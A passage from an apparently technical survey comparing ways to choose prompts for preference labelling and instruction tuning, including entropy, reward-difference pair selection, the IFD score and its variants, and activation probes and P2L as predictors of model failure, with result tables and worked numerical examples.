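The rule for pairs favors a large difference, even though this means that the policy already ranks one answer well above the other. Muldrew and colleagues wanted pairs that the policy ranked confidently but wrongly, since DPO gives these the most weight, and they later found many such errors among the selected pairs. But a confident mistake can't be distinguished from a confident correct ranking until the pair is labeled, so some labels go to pairs that teach the policy little. The rule also can't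 rank pairs in the first round, because the policy is identical to the reference and every implicit reward is zero.

Muldrew and colleagues tested each step alone and both together. A 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continued film reviews in a positive tone, and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model wrote summaries. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the training labels and judged the results on 1,024 test prompts. It compared the reviews with the starting model's, and the summaries with ones written by people. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, in per cent.

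| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Pair difference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

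Choosing prompts by entropy made no difference on average for reviews and added about one point for summaries. Most of the standard errors are around one point, so the gain on summaries is uncertain. Choosing pairs by their reward difference added about three points for reviews and two for summaries. Selecting prompts by entropy before choosing pairs this way added less than one further point for reviews and nothing for summaries. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the pair difference alone, because the entropy estimate adds complexity for little benefit.

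The experiment was also a limited test of entropy, because every prompt within a task asked for the same kind of answer, whereas real requests vary much more.

### Tests on newer models

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared the same four strategies on larger models, as baselines for its own method. GPT-5, which had access to the correct answers, provided 300 labels in each of four rounds. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after the last round.

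| Model and task | Random | Entropy only | Pair difference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 |
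| Qwen3-4B, physics | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

Selecting by entropy beat random selection in five of the six comparisons, and by 1.1 points on average over all six. Selecting by the pair difference gained 2.3 points on average, again about twice as much as entropy. Xu and colleagues do not report how much these figures vary between repeated runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise. The problems also have only one correct answer each, so when the final answers vary widely, some must be wrong.

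The results were worse on open-ended requests. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied both of Muldrew and colleagues' steps to four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels and judged the trained policies. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. On general instructions with GPT-5 models as judges, Qwen2.5-7B won 53% to 58% of the time against its starting version after random selection, but only 49% to 52% after active selection. Each cycle of selection and training took about 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

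Oh and colleagues found one possible benefit of active selection. In some harmlessness experiments, training on random pairs occasionally ruined the policy, and active selection prevented this. Gemma-2B's average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points after random selection, depending on the reward model, and hardly changed after active selection. The protection was unreliable, however. On general instructions with one of the same reward models, active selection lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy by 9.4 points, while random selection did no harm.

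This study always used the two steps together, so it can't show whether the choice of prompts or the choice of pairs caused the poor result. The training also differed from the original in that Oh and colleagues kept updating the same policy instead of resetting it each round. Still, the result weakens the case for using entropy on the kind of prompts most developers need to choose among.

Two successors replaced the entropy of the policy's answers with other measures. *ActiveDPO* (2025) derives its measure of uncertainty from the model's gradients, which indicate how training would change its parameters. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) combines the uncertainty of a preference model with an entropy term that measures how varied the selected prompts are.

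### Adding or averaging log-probabilities

Muldrew and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which gives longer answers higher entropy. For example, if a policy names a bakery in 5 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 2.0 per token, and explains how to bake sourdough in 400 tokens with an average of 0.3, the totals are 10 for the bakery answer and 120 for the sourdough answer.

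| Prompt | Tokens in answer | Average per token | Sum | Perplexity of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a bakery | 5 | 2.0 | 10 | 7.4 |
| Explain how to bake sourdough | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 1.35 |

The sum ranks the sourdough prompt far higher, although the policy could easily predict most of the words in that answer. Even if the policy picked each of the short answer's five tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the total would be only $5 \times \log 100{,}000 \approx 58$, still less than the total for the sourdough answer. In a mixed pool, selecting by summed entropy would therefore mostly select prompts with long answers. The problem was probably smaller in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, where all the answers within a task were of the same type.

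Averaging per token, a correction that Malinin and Gales proposed in 2020 according to *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023), reverses the order. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this amounts to assuming longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That is sometimes roughly true, but a long answer can also contain more points where several continuations are plausible.

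The average can hide uncertainty about an important decision. If a policy is equally likely to recommend or reject an operation, that choice adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the sum, regardless of the answer's length. In a 400-token answer, it adds only 0.0017 to the average, and a few unusual adjectives could easily add more.

### How 2D-Curri-DPO scores a prompt

Li and Zhang (2025), in *2D-Curri-DPO*, define prompt complexity by how much the perplexity of different answers varies. The reference model, normally the policy before preference training, samples ten answers to a prompt. A separate, fixed language model then computes the perplexity of each answer, and the score is their standard deviation:

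$$\mathrm{PC}(x) = \operatorname{SD}\big(\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{LM}}(y^{(1)} \mid x),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{LM}}(y^{(10)} \mid x)\big)$$

The score is based on responses but needs no labels. It differs from the policy's own perplexity because the policy's starting version only writes the answers, and another model evaluates them.

If nine answers have a perplexity of 4 and one has a perplexity of 14, the standard deviation is 3.2, but if all ten have a perplexity of 14, it is zero. The score is therefore high when perplexity varies between answers, and a single strange answer can determine it. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, so a fluent wrong answer can have the same perplexity as a correct one. The score therefore doesn't necessarily capture variation in the quality of the answers, although Li and Zhang describe it as doing so.

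Their example of a complex prompt is "Prove Goldbach's Conjecture", an unsolved problem in number theory. If a policy replied each time that the problem is still open, its ten answers would probably be similar, and the prompt would get a low score.

The paper also defines the score inconsistently. The method section gives the formula above, but the experiments section names a different measure, "Multi-Model Quality Consensus", without defining it, so it is unclear which score produced the published results. Li and Zhang used the score to decide the order of training, so their experiments don't test whether it identifies prompts worth labelling.

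### Many possible answers without difficulty

The main objection to using entropy to measure difficulty is that open-ended prompts, such as a request for a bakery name, have high entropy even when they are easy.

How much this matters depends on the policy's earlier training. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a base model and its instruction-trained version each answered eight vague requests, such as "Think of a food", 50 times per request. The instruction-trained version's answers covered a much narrower range of topics. A policy with such training may therefore have fairly low entropy on an open-ended prompt even when many other answers would be acceptable.

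One reply to the objection is to measure how much the model's answers vary in meaning instead of wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar call this semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers and uses a small model to group those that imply each other in the context of the question. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the ordinary entropy and the semantic entropy are both 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. In tests on factual questions, semantic entropy was better than ordinary entropy at predicting whether a model's answers were correct. They did not use semantic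 entropy to choose training data.

This reply accounts for paraphrases but not for the bakery example, where ten different names are ten different meanings. If each name has a probability of 0.1, the semantic entropy is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, more than twice the value for a model that gets the capital of France wrong half the time. High semantic entropy therefore indicates difficulty only when the different answers can't all be right.

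Long answers cause another problem, because two essays on the same subject rarely imply each other. If each of eight sampled essays forms its own group and all the groups count equally, every essay prompt gets the same score, $\log 8 \approx 2.1$, which is the maximum for eight answers. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a looser test of equivalence to make the measure work on longer texts, but this may also group answers that differ in ways a labeller would care about.

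Semantic entropy is used more in reasoning tasks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it to order training problems from easy to hard. EMPO, a training method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), discards prompts with very low semantic entropy and also those with very high semantic entropy, where the answers are too scattered to provide a reliable signal. Selecting only the highest-scoring prompts would therefore keep the high-entropy prompts that EMPO discards.

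Solutions are easy to group when a task has a short final answer. Xu and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem and measured how many reached the same result. With Llama3-8B, this agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the task, after the first round of training, and at above 0.95 after the fourth.

Even so, a policy can repeat the same mistake. Xu and colleagues looked for such cases among high-agreement problems by picking those least similar to problems the policy had already answered correctly. GPT-5 rated the answer marked as better below the other answer in 83% to 87% of the pairs selected this way. Choosing only high-entropy prompts would miss these errors.

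## The instruction-following difficulty score

An answer's perplexity depends on both the prompt and the answer's own wording. A list of rare orchids has high perplexity even when it answers a request for rare orchids. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is meant to remove the effect of the wording. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind Arena-Hard, devised it in *From Quantity to Quality* to choose instruction-tuning data.

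### With and without the prompt

The calculation needs a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, and a language model:

1. The model reads the prompt followed by the answer. The average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens is the loss with the prompt, $L(y \mid x)$.
2. The model reads the answer alone, which gives the loss without the prompt, $L(y)$.
3. The score is the first loss divided by the second.

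$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)} = \frac{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The losses below are invented, but they show what different values mean.

| Prompt | Answer | Loss with prompt | Loss without | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct the punctuation: its raining again" | "It's raining again." | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
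| "Write a story about a lighthouse." | A story about a lighthouse | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| "Suggest a name for my bakery." | "The capital of France is Paris." | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.10 |

A value near 0 means the prompt makes the answer almost certain. A value near 1 means the prompt hardly helps the model predict the answer. A value above 1 means the answer is less predictable with the prompt than without it, as when the prompt asks for a bakery name and the answer is a fact about France.

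Extra context normally makes text easier to predict, so Li and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign that the prompt and the answer don't match. They discard those examples and train on the highest-scoring ones that remain. This rule can also remove good examples, since the model may assign a low probability to a correct answer that rejects a false assumption in the prompt. It also means that an example that scores 0.99 ranks among the most valuable in the dataset while one that scores 1.01 is discarded, even though the prompt barely changes how predictable either answer is.

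A high score doesn't always mean that a task is hard. In Alpaca, the most common requests in the top 5% of scores were to write or generate a story, and the most common in the bottom 5% were to rewrite or edit a sentence. Li and colleagues conclude that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. A simpler explanation is that an edited sentence repeats most of the words in its prompt, while most of the words in a story are new. If so, open-ended prompts can get high IFD scores even when they are easy, as they can with entropy.

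### A ratio of losses or of perplexities

Two versions of the formula are in circulation. The original divides one loss by another. Largely the same team later published Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, which divides perplexities instead. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, this second version depends only on the difference between the two losses:

$$\mathrm{IFD}_{\mathrm{PPL}}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)} = \exp\big(L(y \mid x) - L(y)\big)$$

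Both versions are below 1 exactly when the prompt lowers the loss, so they discard the same examples. But they can rank the remaining examples in opposite orders.

| Example | Loss with prompt | Loss without | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

A is harder by the ratio of losses, because 60% of its original loss remains after the model sees the prompt, compared with 50% for B. But B is harder by the ratio of perplexities, because the prompt lowers its loss by only 0.3 per token, compared with 0.8 for A.

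In the second version, the ratio of perplexities also has a lower bound of $\exp(-L(y))$, because a loss can't be negative. This bound is 0.55 for B and 0.74 for an answer with a loss of 0.3 without its prompt. Selecting the highest ratios therefore favours answers that were already easy to predict without the prompt, even when the prompt removes all the remaining uncertainty.

Published results for "IFD" may thus be based on different rankings, so a developer who uses an existing tool should check which formula it applies. OpenDCAI's *SuperfilteringFilter* (2025), a ready-made component for data pipelines, computes the ratio of perplexities with GPT-2 and sets the upper limit at 1 by default.

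### The first results

Li and colleagues first briefly trained the scoring model to follow instructions. They grouped the prompts into 100 clusters by similarity, took ten examples from each, and trained the model on these 1,000 examples for one pass. They then used this model to score the whole dataset and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the top-scoring examples.

With LLaMA-7B, the top 5% of Alpaca's 52,002 examples produced a better model than the full dataset. Three people compared the two models' answers to 100 instructions. By majority vote, the model trained on the selection won 49 comparisons, lost 26 and tied the rest. On WizardLM, a dataset of more elaborate prompts, a model trained on the top 10% won 37 and lost 31, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both selections lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about five points.

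Two control experiments support the design of the score. Training on the lowest-scoring examples gave the worst results of any method tested, so the direction of the ranking matters. Training on examples with a high loss given the prompt, without dividing by the loss of the answer alone, did much worse than training on the full dataset. The practice stage also helped, but 300 examples gave most of the benefit. Even without practice, training on the top-scoring 10% beat training on the full dataset.

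### A small model as the scorer

Scoring with the model that will be trained requires running a large model over every example twice. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues asked whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, could replace LLaMA2-7B, which is more than 50 times larger. They scored three instruction datasets with both models and the mid-sized GPT-Neo, then compared the rankings.

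| Dataset | Rank correlation, GPT-2 | Rank correlation, GPT-Neo | Shared top 5%, GPT-2 | Shared top 15%, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 0.80 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 0.89 | 42% | 61% |

The correlations are high, but selecting only the top-scoring examples gives rather different results with GPT-2 than with LLaMA2-7B. On Alpaca, 28% of the examples in GPT-2's top 5% were also in LLaMA2-7B's top 5%. Two random selections of that size would share about 5%, so the smaller model is clearly useful but not a close substitute.

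Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the answers of models trained on selected subsets of Alpaca with those of a model trained on all of it. They report the margin of wins over losses as a share of all comparisons. For LLaMA2-7B trained on 5% of the data, the margin was 13 percentage points when GPT-2 had chosen the examples and 30 when LLaMA2-7B had chosen them. Random selection gave a margin of −6 points, and selection by perplexity gave −74. GPT-2 scored the dataset in 8 minutes, while LLaMA2-7B took 161.

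These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced LLaMA2-7B. The idea that a small model can score data for a larger one has outlasted them. But scoring with GPT-2 loses part of IFD's original appeal, which was that it measured difficulty for the model about to be trained, because each example gets the same score whichever model will learn from it.

### Informative tokens and small changes in wording

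Many tokens in an answer don't depend on the prompt at all. In an answer that begins by mentioning a famous scientist, "Einstein" is easy to predict after "Albert" whatever the prompt was. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, compute how much the prompt changes the log-probability of each token:

$$\Delta_t = \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The ratio of perplexities is then $\exp(-\bar\Delta)$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average over all the answer's tokens. If every token had a $\Delta_t$ of 0.01, the score would be 0.99, near the top of the ranking, even though no part of the answer depended much on the prompt. In Alpaca-GPT4, about 22% of answer tokens changed by 0.01 or less when scored with GPT-2, and about 28% did with the larger Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

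Fu and colleagues therefore rank all the answer tokens in the dataset by the absolute value of $\Delta_t$, and average $\Delta_t$ over only those of an answer's tokens that fall in the top half or top three quarters. For example, if eight of an answer's ten tokens have a $\Delta_t$ of 0 and the other two have a $\Delta_t$ of 1.5, ordinary IFD gives $\exp(-0.3) = 0.74$. If only those two are kept, the new score is $\exp(-1.5) = 0.22$, because the prompt made them much more likely. An answer whose ten tokens all had a $\Delta_t$ of 0.3 would also get 0.74 from ordinary IFD, but its score would stay the same if all its tokens were kept. An answer with no tokens above the cutoff has no score.

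The second problem is that small changes in wording can move the score a lot. One prompt in Alpaca-GPT4 asks for the average of four whole numbers. When Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean", both versions of the score dropped sharply, though the task was the same.

To address this, they prefer examples whose scores stay high under small disturbances. Paraphrasing every example would be laborious, so they add random noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. They do this 30 times per example and record the mean and variance of the scores. To fill a budget of 2,600 examples, they would take the 5,200 with the highest means and keep the half with the lowest variance. This noise only approximates a change of wording, and a stable score could still be wrong.

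Fu and colleagues tested the method by using GPT-2 scores to select 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 and training two newer models on that subset. The table gives the average score over eight benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 42.2 | 52.5 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 49.7 |
| 5% with the longest answers | 46.8 | 56.9 |
| Top 5% by IFD | 46.9 | 56.8 |
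| T-SHIRT, top three quarters of tokens | 47.7 | 57.5 |

T-SHIRT improves on IFD by less than one point for either model. On the six benchmarks that don't use a judge model, either change alone accounted for most of the gain, and combining them added little. Scoring with T-SHIRT took about 40 minutes, compared with about 12 for ordinary IFD.

IFD's lead over random selection is much larger, but it comes mostly from one test. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 33.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on random examples, and 86.5% after training on examples selected by IFD. That difference accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points between their averages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same test accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Selecting the longest answers, which requires no model, did about as well as IFD on average. On AlpacaEval 2, with the correction for length, selecting by length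 did better than IFD and T-SHIRT for both models.

### Discarding values of 1 or more in 2026

*Quality over Quantity* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still uses the original formula in VeriSelector, which chooses training examples for models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. VeriSelector first runs each program through tests written by GPT-4o and drops those that fail. It computes the ratio of losses for the rest, discards every example with a ratio of 1 or more, and groups what remains by the content of the prompt and the structure of the circuit. It then takes the highest-scoring examples from each group, in proportion to the group's size.

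As Shen and colleagues point out, the limit of 1 follows from the definition and needs no tuning. It guarantees that the prompt lowers the scoring model's loss on every remaining answer, but it doesn't show that 1 is the best cutoff for separating useful examples from harmful ones. The paper reports no ablation test that removes only the IFD step.

The paper includes the original IFD method as a baseline. The table shows the estimated percentage of test problems each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over three benchmarks. Every method except full-dataset training used 20% of the data for Qwen2.5-Coder and 25% for the other models.

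| Model | Full dataset | Random | IFD alone | VeriSelector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 37.2 | 40.8 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 32.3 | 33.5 | 35.9 | 38.7 |
| SeedCoder 8B | 37.7 | 45.5 | 44.4 | 48.9 |

IFD alone beat random selection by two to three points for two models and lost by about one point for the third. VeriSelector did best for all three, but the tests and the grouping may explain much of its advantage over IFD alone. Even random selection beat the full dataset for every model, so part of each method's apparent benefit came from training on fewer examples.

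### Two answers and two scores

All these experiments used instruction tuning, where each prompt has a single answer that the developer assumes is good. A high score can then plausibly mean that the model should learn to give this answer to this prompt but hasn't yet.

A preference pair has two scores, one for each answer. One or both answers may be poor, and an answer that ignores the prompt will score high because the prompt doesn't help predict it. The cut-off at 1 catches only the worst cases, so a vague answer that would suit almost any prompt might score 0.95 and make its prompt look difficult.

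The next example uses invented losses for two prompts. The first asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a grandmother would understand, and the rejected answer strays into advice about the weather. The second asks for a bakery name with a short explanation, and both answers are on topic.

| Prompt | Answer | Loss with prompt | Loss without | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
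| Blue sky | Chosen | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Blue sky | Rejected | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Bakery | Chosen | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Bakery | Rejected | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Under both formulas, the bakery prompt is harder when scored on the chosen answers, but the sky prompt is harder when scored on the rejected ones. A developer with the budget for one label would choose a different prompt depending on which answer they scored.

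Scoring the chosen answer, as Yu and colleagues did on WildChat pairs, is closest to the original use of IFD, but a developer who wants to save labels has only unjudged answers to score. In the example, the ranking would then depend on which answer to the sky question the policy produced first. The bakery prompt would rank higher if that was the good answer, which scores 0.50, and the sky prompt would rank higher if it was the bad one, whichever bakery answer the developer scored.

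Averaging the scores of several answers would make this less of a lottery, but it changes what the score measures. Suppose the policy writes the answers itself, sampling from its own unaltered probabilities $\pi$, and then scores them. The average effect of the prompt on an answer's total log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot)\big) \ge 0$$

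The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how much the prompt changes what the policy writes. It can't be negative, so IFD values above 1 should be uncommon among a policy's own answers, and the cut-off is of little use. The prompts with the highest average scores would tend to be those that change the policy's output least, such as "Write something." But a policy can fail badly at a prompt that changes its output a great deal. If it always answers the request for a 23-word sentence about rain with a fluent sentence of 19 words, the prompt has clearly shaped the answer, so the IFD would be low despite the failure.

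Unlike a prompt-only score, IFD also requires generating answers before selecting prompts. With 20,000 prompts and a budget of 5,000 labels, random selection requires 10,000 answers, two for each selected prompt. IFD requires at least one answer to every prompt in the pool and a second for each of the 5,000 selected, or at least 25,000 in total. Generating them may still be cheap compared with paying people for 5,000 judgements, but the extra answers are worthwhile only if a score from one unjudged answer picks better prompts than chance does.

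## Predicting failure before the model answers

A failure predictor estimates the probability that the policy will answer a prompt badly, before the policy writes anything. It is trained on prompts with answers that a person or program has already graded. Complexity scores rate the request, and perplexity and IFD measure how predictable a text is, so none of them directly measures whether the policy answers well. Most of the evidence on failure predictors comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

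### What counts as a failure

On a mathematics problem, failure means a wrong final answer. An open-ended prompt such as "Suggest a name for my bakery" has no wrong answers in this sense, so the developer needs another standard. For example, the developer could count an answer as a failure if a reward model scores it below a threshold, or if a judge prefers a reference model's answer.

A fixed threshold is risky because developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference, and $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model might score all bakery names around 2 and all explanations of the blue sky around 6, so a threshold of 4 would mark every bakery name as a failure, including the good ones. Comparing each answer with a reference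 model's answer to the same prompt removes $c$, but the failure rate then depends on the reference. A policy that loses 90% of comparisons with a much stronger model might lose only half against its own earlier version.

With either standard, the predictor also learns the judge's mistakes. If a judge misgrades 15% of answers at random, a prompt with a true failure rate of 0.05 appears to have a rate of $0.05 \times 0.85 + 0.95 \times 0.15 \approx 0.19$. Random errors pull every rate towards 0.5. Systematic errors can do more damage. A judge that marks down short answers might always reject "Paris" as the answer to "What is the capital of France?", and the predictor would then learn to predict failure on simple factual questions that the policy answers correctly.

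### Order and calibration

A good predictor should rank prompts correctly by how likely the model is to fail on them, and its probabilities should match the observed failure rates. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order matches the actual one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Calibration is how well the probabilities match the failure rates. For example, if a predictor assigns a group of prompts a 0.3 probability of failure, about 30% of the sampled answers to those prompts should fail. Each hypothetical predictor below does well on only one of these measures.

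| True failure rate | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Predictor A has a rank correlation of 1, but a developer who wanted prompts that fail half the time would pick the one it predicts at 0.45, which fails 90% of the time. Predictor B's predictions are correct on average but useless for choosing among prompts. A developer who only wants the prompts with the highest predictions needs a correct ranking, but selecting prompts within a particular range also requires calibration. If the ranking is good, a small set of graded prompts is often enough to correct the probabilities. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities.

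The measured failure rate is uncertain. For a prompt that the model fails half the time, a rate estimated from eight answers has a standard error of 0.18, so even a perfect predictor would seem to make errors when checked against it.

### Reading the policy's activations

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model that predicts something from these numbers. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how often a model would solve a problem. They sampled 50 answers per question from the smaller models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, and recorded the share that was correct. They then fitted a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the prompt to these success rates. Once trained, the probe can score a new prompt after the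 model reads it once, so the model doesn't have to answer it.

In one test, Lugoloobi and colleagues used problems from a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. They trained the probes on 640 questions, used another 160 to choose the settings, and tested the probes on 2,975 others. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured success. TF-IDF is a simple method that looks only at which words a question contains.

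| Predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Question length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probe always beat the simpler methods, but it became less accurate as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer before answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the model's chance of success harder to extract. Part of the decline may instead come from using only five answers per question. A model that solves most problems will get all five answers right on many questions, and these ties leave little ranking for the probe to predict.

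They also tested whether probes could separate success from failure, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. When the model gave its single most likely answer, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 0.84 across three mathematics datasets, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF. The probe's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68. On programming problems, the probe scored higher than TF-IDF for one model (0.91 versus 0.86) and lower for another (0.81 versus 0.83).

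The same activations predicted how hard students had found the competition problems, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, much better than they predicted the model's own success. Difficulty for students and difficulty for the model also diverged as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. Complexity ratings can therefore be misleading, because a problem that looks hard to a person or a judge model can still be easy for the policy.

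*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes transfer to other kinds of question. Probes trained on trivia predicted whether models would answer correctly on other factual datasets, and did so better than the models' own stated confidence. They were much weaker on school mathematics, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7 according to Lugoloobi and colleagues. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

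For open-ended chat, *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) comes closest. It uses the prompt's activations to forecast the answer's activations, then uses that forecast to predict whether the answer will show certain behaviours. On held-out prompts, this worked better than predicting the behaviours directly from the prompt, though some gains were small. But the labels describe what the answer does, not whether anyone would prefer it. To build a preference probe, a developer would first have to grade answers to several hundred prompts, probably with a reward model.

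### Learning from past comparisons

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model, P2L, on up to 1.5 million human preference votes from Chatbot Arena. For a prompt $z$, P2L estimates a strength $\theta_m(z)$ for each of 130 language models. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the difference between two strengths into a predicted vote.

P2L can rate the same model as strong on poems and weak on code, whereas an ordinary leaderboard gives it one strength for all prompts. If a policy had a strength of 0.4 on a coding prompt and a reference model had 1.6, the policy would lose about 77% of the time. If the policy had 1.1 on a birthday poem and the reference model had 0.9, the policy would lose about 45% of the time.

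To build P2L, Frick and colleagues took small language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs the strengths, and trained each model for one pass over the votes. They tested the predictions on 41,507 held-out comparisons among 34 widely used models, using the average negative log-probability of the actual vote, which penalizes both bad ordering and bad calibration. On this measure, P2L's improvement over the ordinary leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over treating all outcomes as equally likely.

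Frick and colleagues also used P2L to send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. On Chatbot Arena, the best version scored 1,389, compared with 1,364 for the strongest individual model it could choose. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, the 7-billion-parameter version also beat every individual model in its pool. These results show that P2L can predict which model is better for a prompt, but it could rank the models accurately even on a prompt that all of them fail.

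A second version of P2L addresses this problem. Voters on Chatbot Arena can declare a tie in which both answers are bad, and Frick and colleagues used these votes to fix a zero point for the strengths. For two models, $A$ and $B$,

$$P(\text{both bad} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_A(z)} + e^{\theta_B(z)}}$$

If two models each have a strength of 2, there is about a 6% chance that both disappoint the voter. This rises to 33% when both strengths are 0, and to 79% when both are −2. Adding the constant $c$ to both strengths would change this probability, so the strengths no longer have an arbitrary offset. This version also estimates the chance of an ordinary tie on each prompt, which could help a developer avoid prompts where labellers see no difference.

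P2L is hard to use for preference training because it covers only the models in its training votes. A policy that a developer is still training has no votes, and it would change before people could cast enough of them. The developer could instead use the strength of a similar public model, if the same prompts are difficult for both. Frick and colleagues used P2L to compare and route models and did not test it for choosing training prompts.

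### Updating the estimate during training

A developer who trains in several rounds can also learn from the results of earlier rounds. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, present a method called MoPPS that keeps two counts for each prompt, $a$ for successes and $b$ for failures. Both start at 1. When the policy gives $k$ answers to the prompt and $s$ of them are correct, the counts become

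$$a' = \lambda a + (1-\lambda) + s, \qquad b' = \lambda b + (1-\lambda) + (k - s)$$

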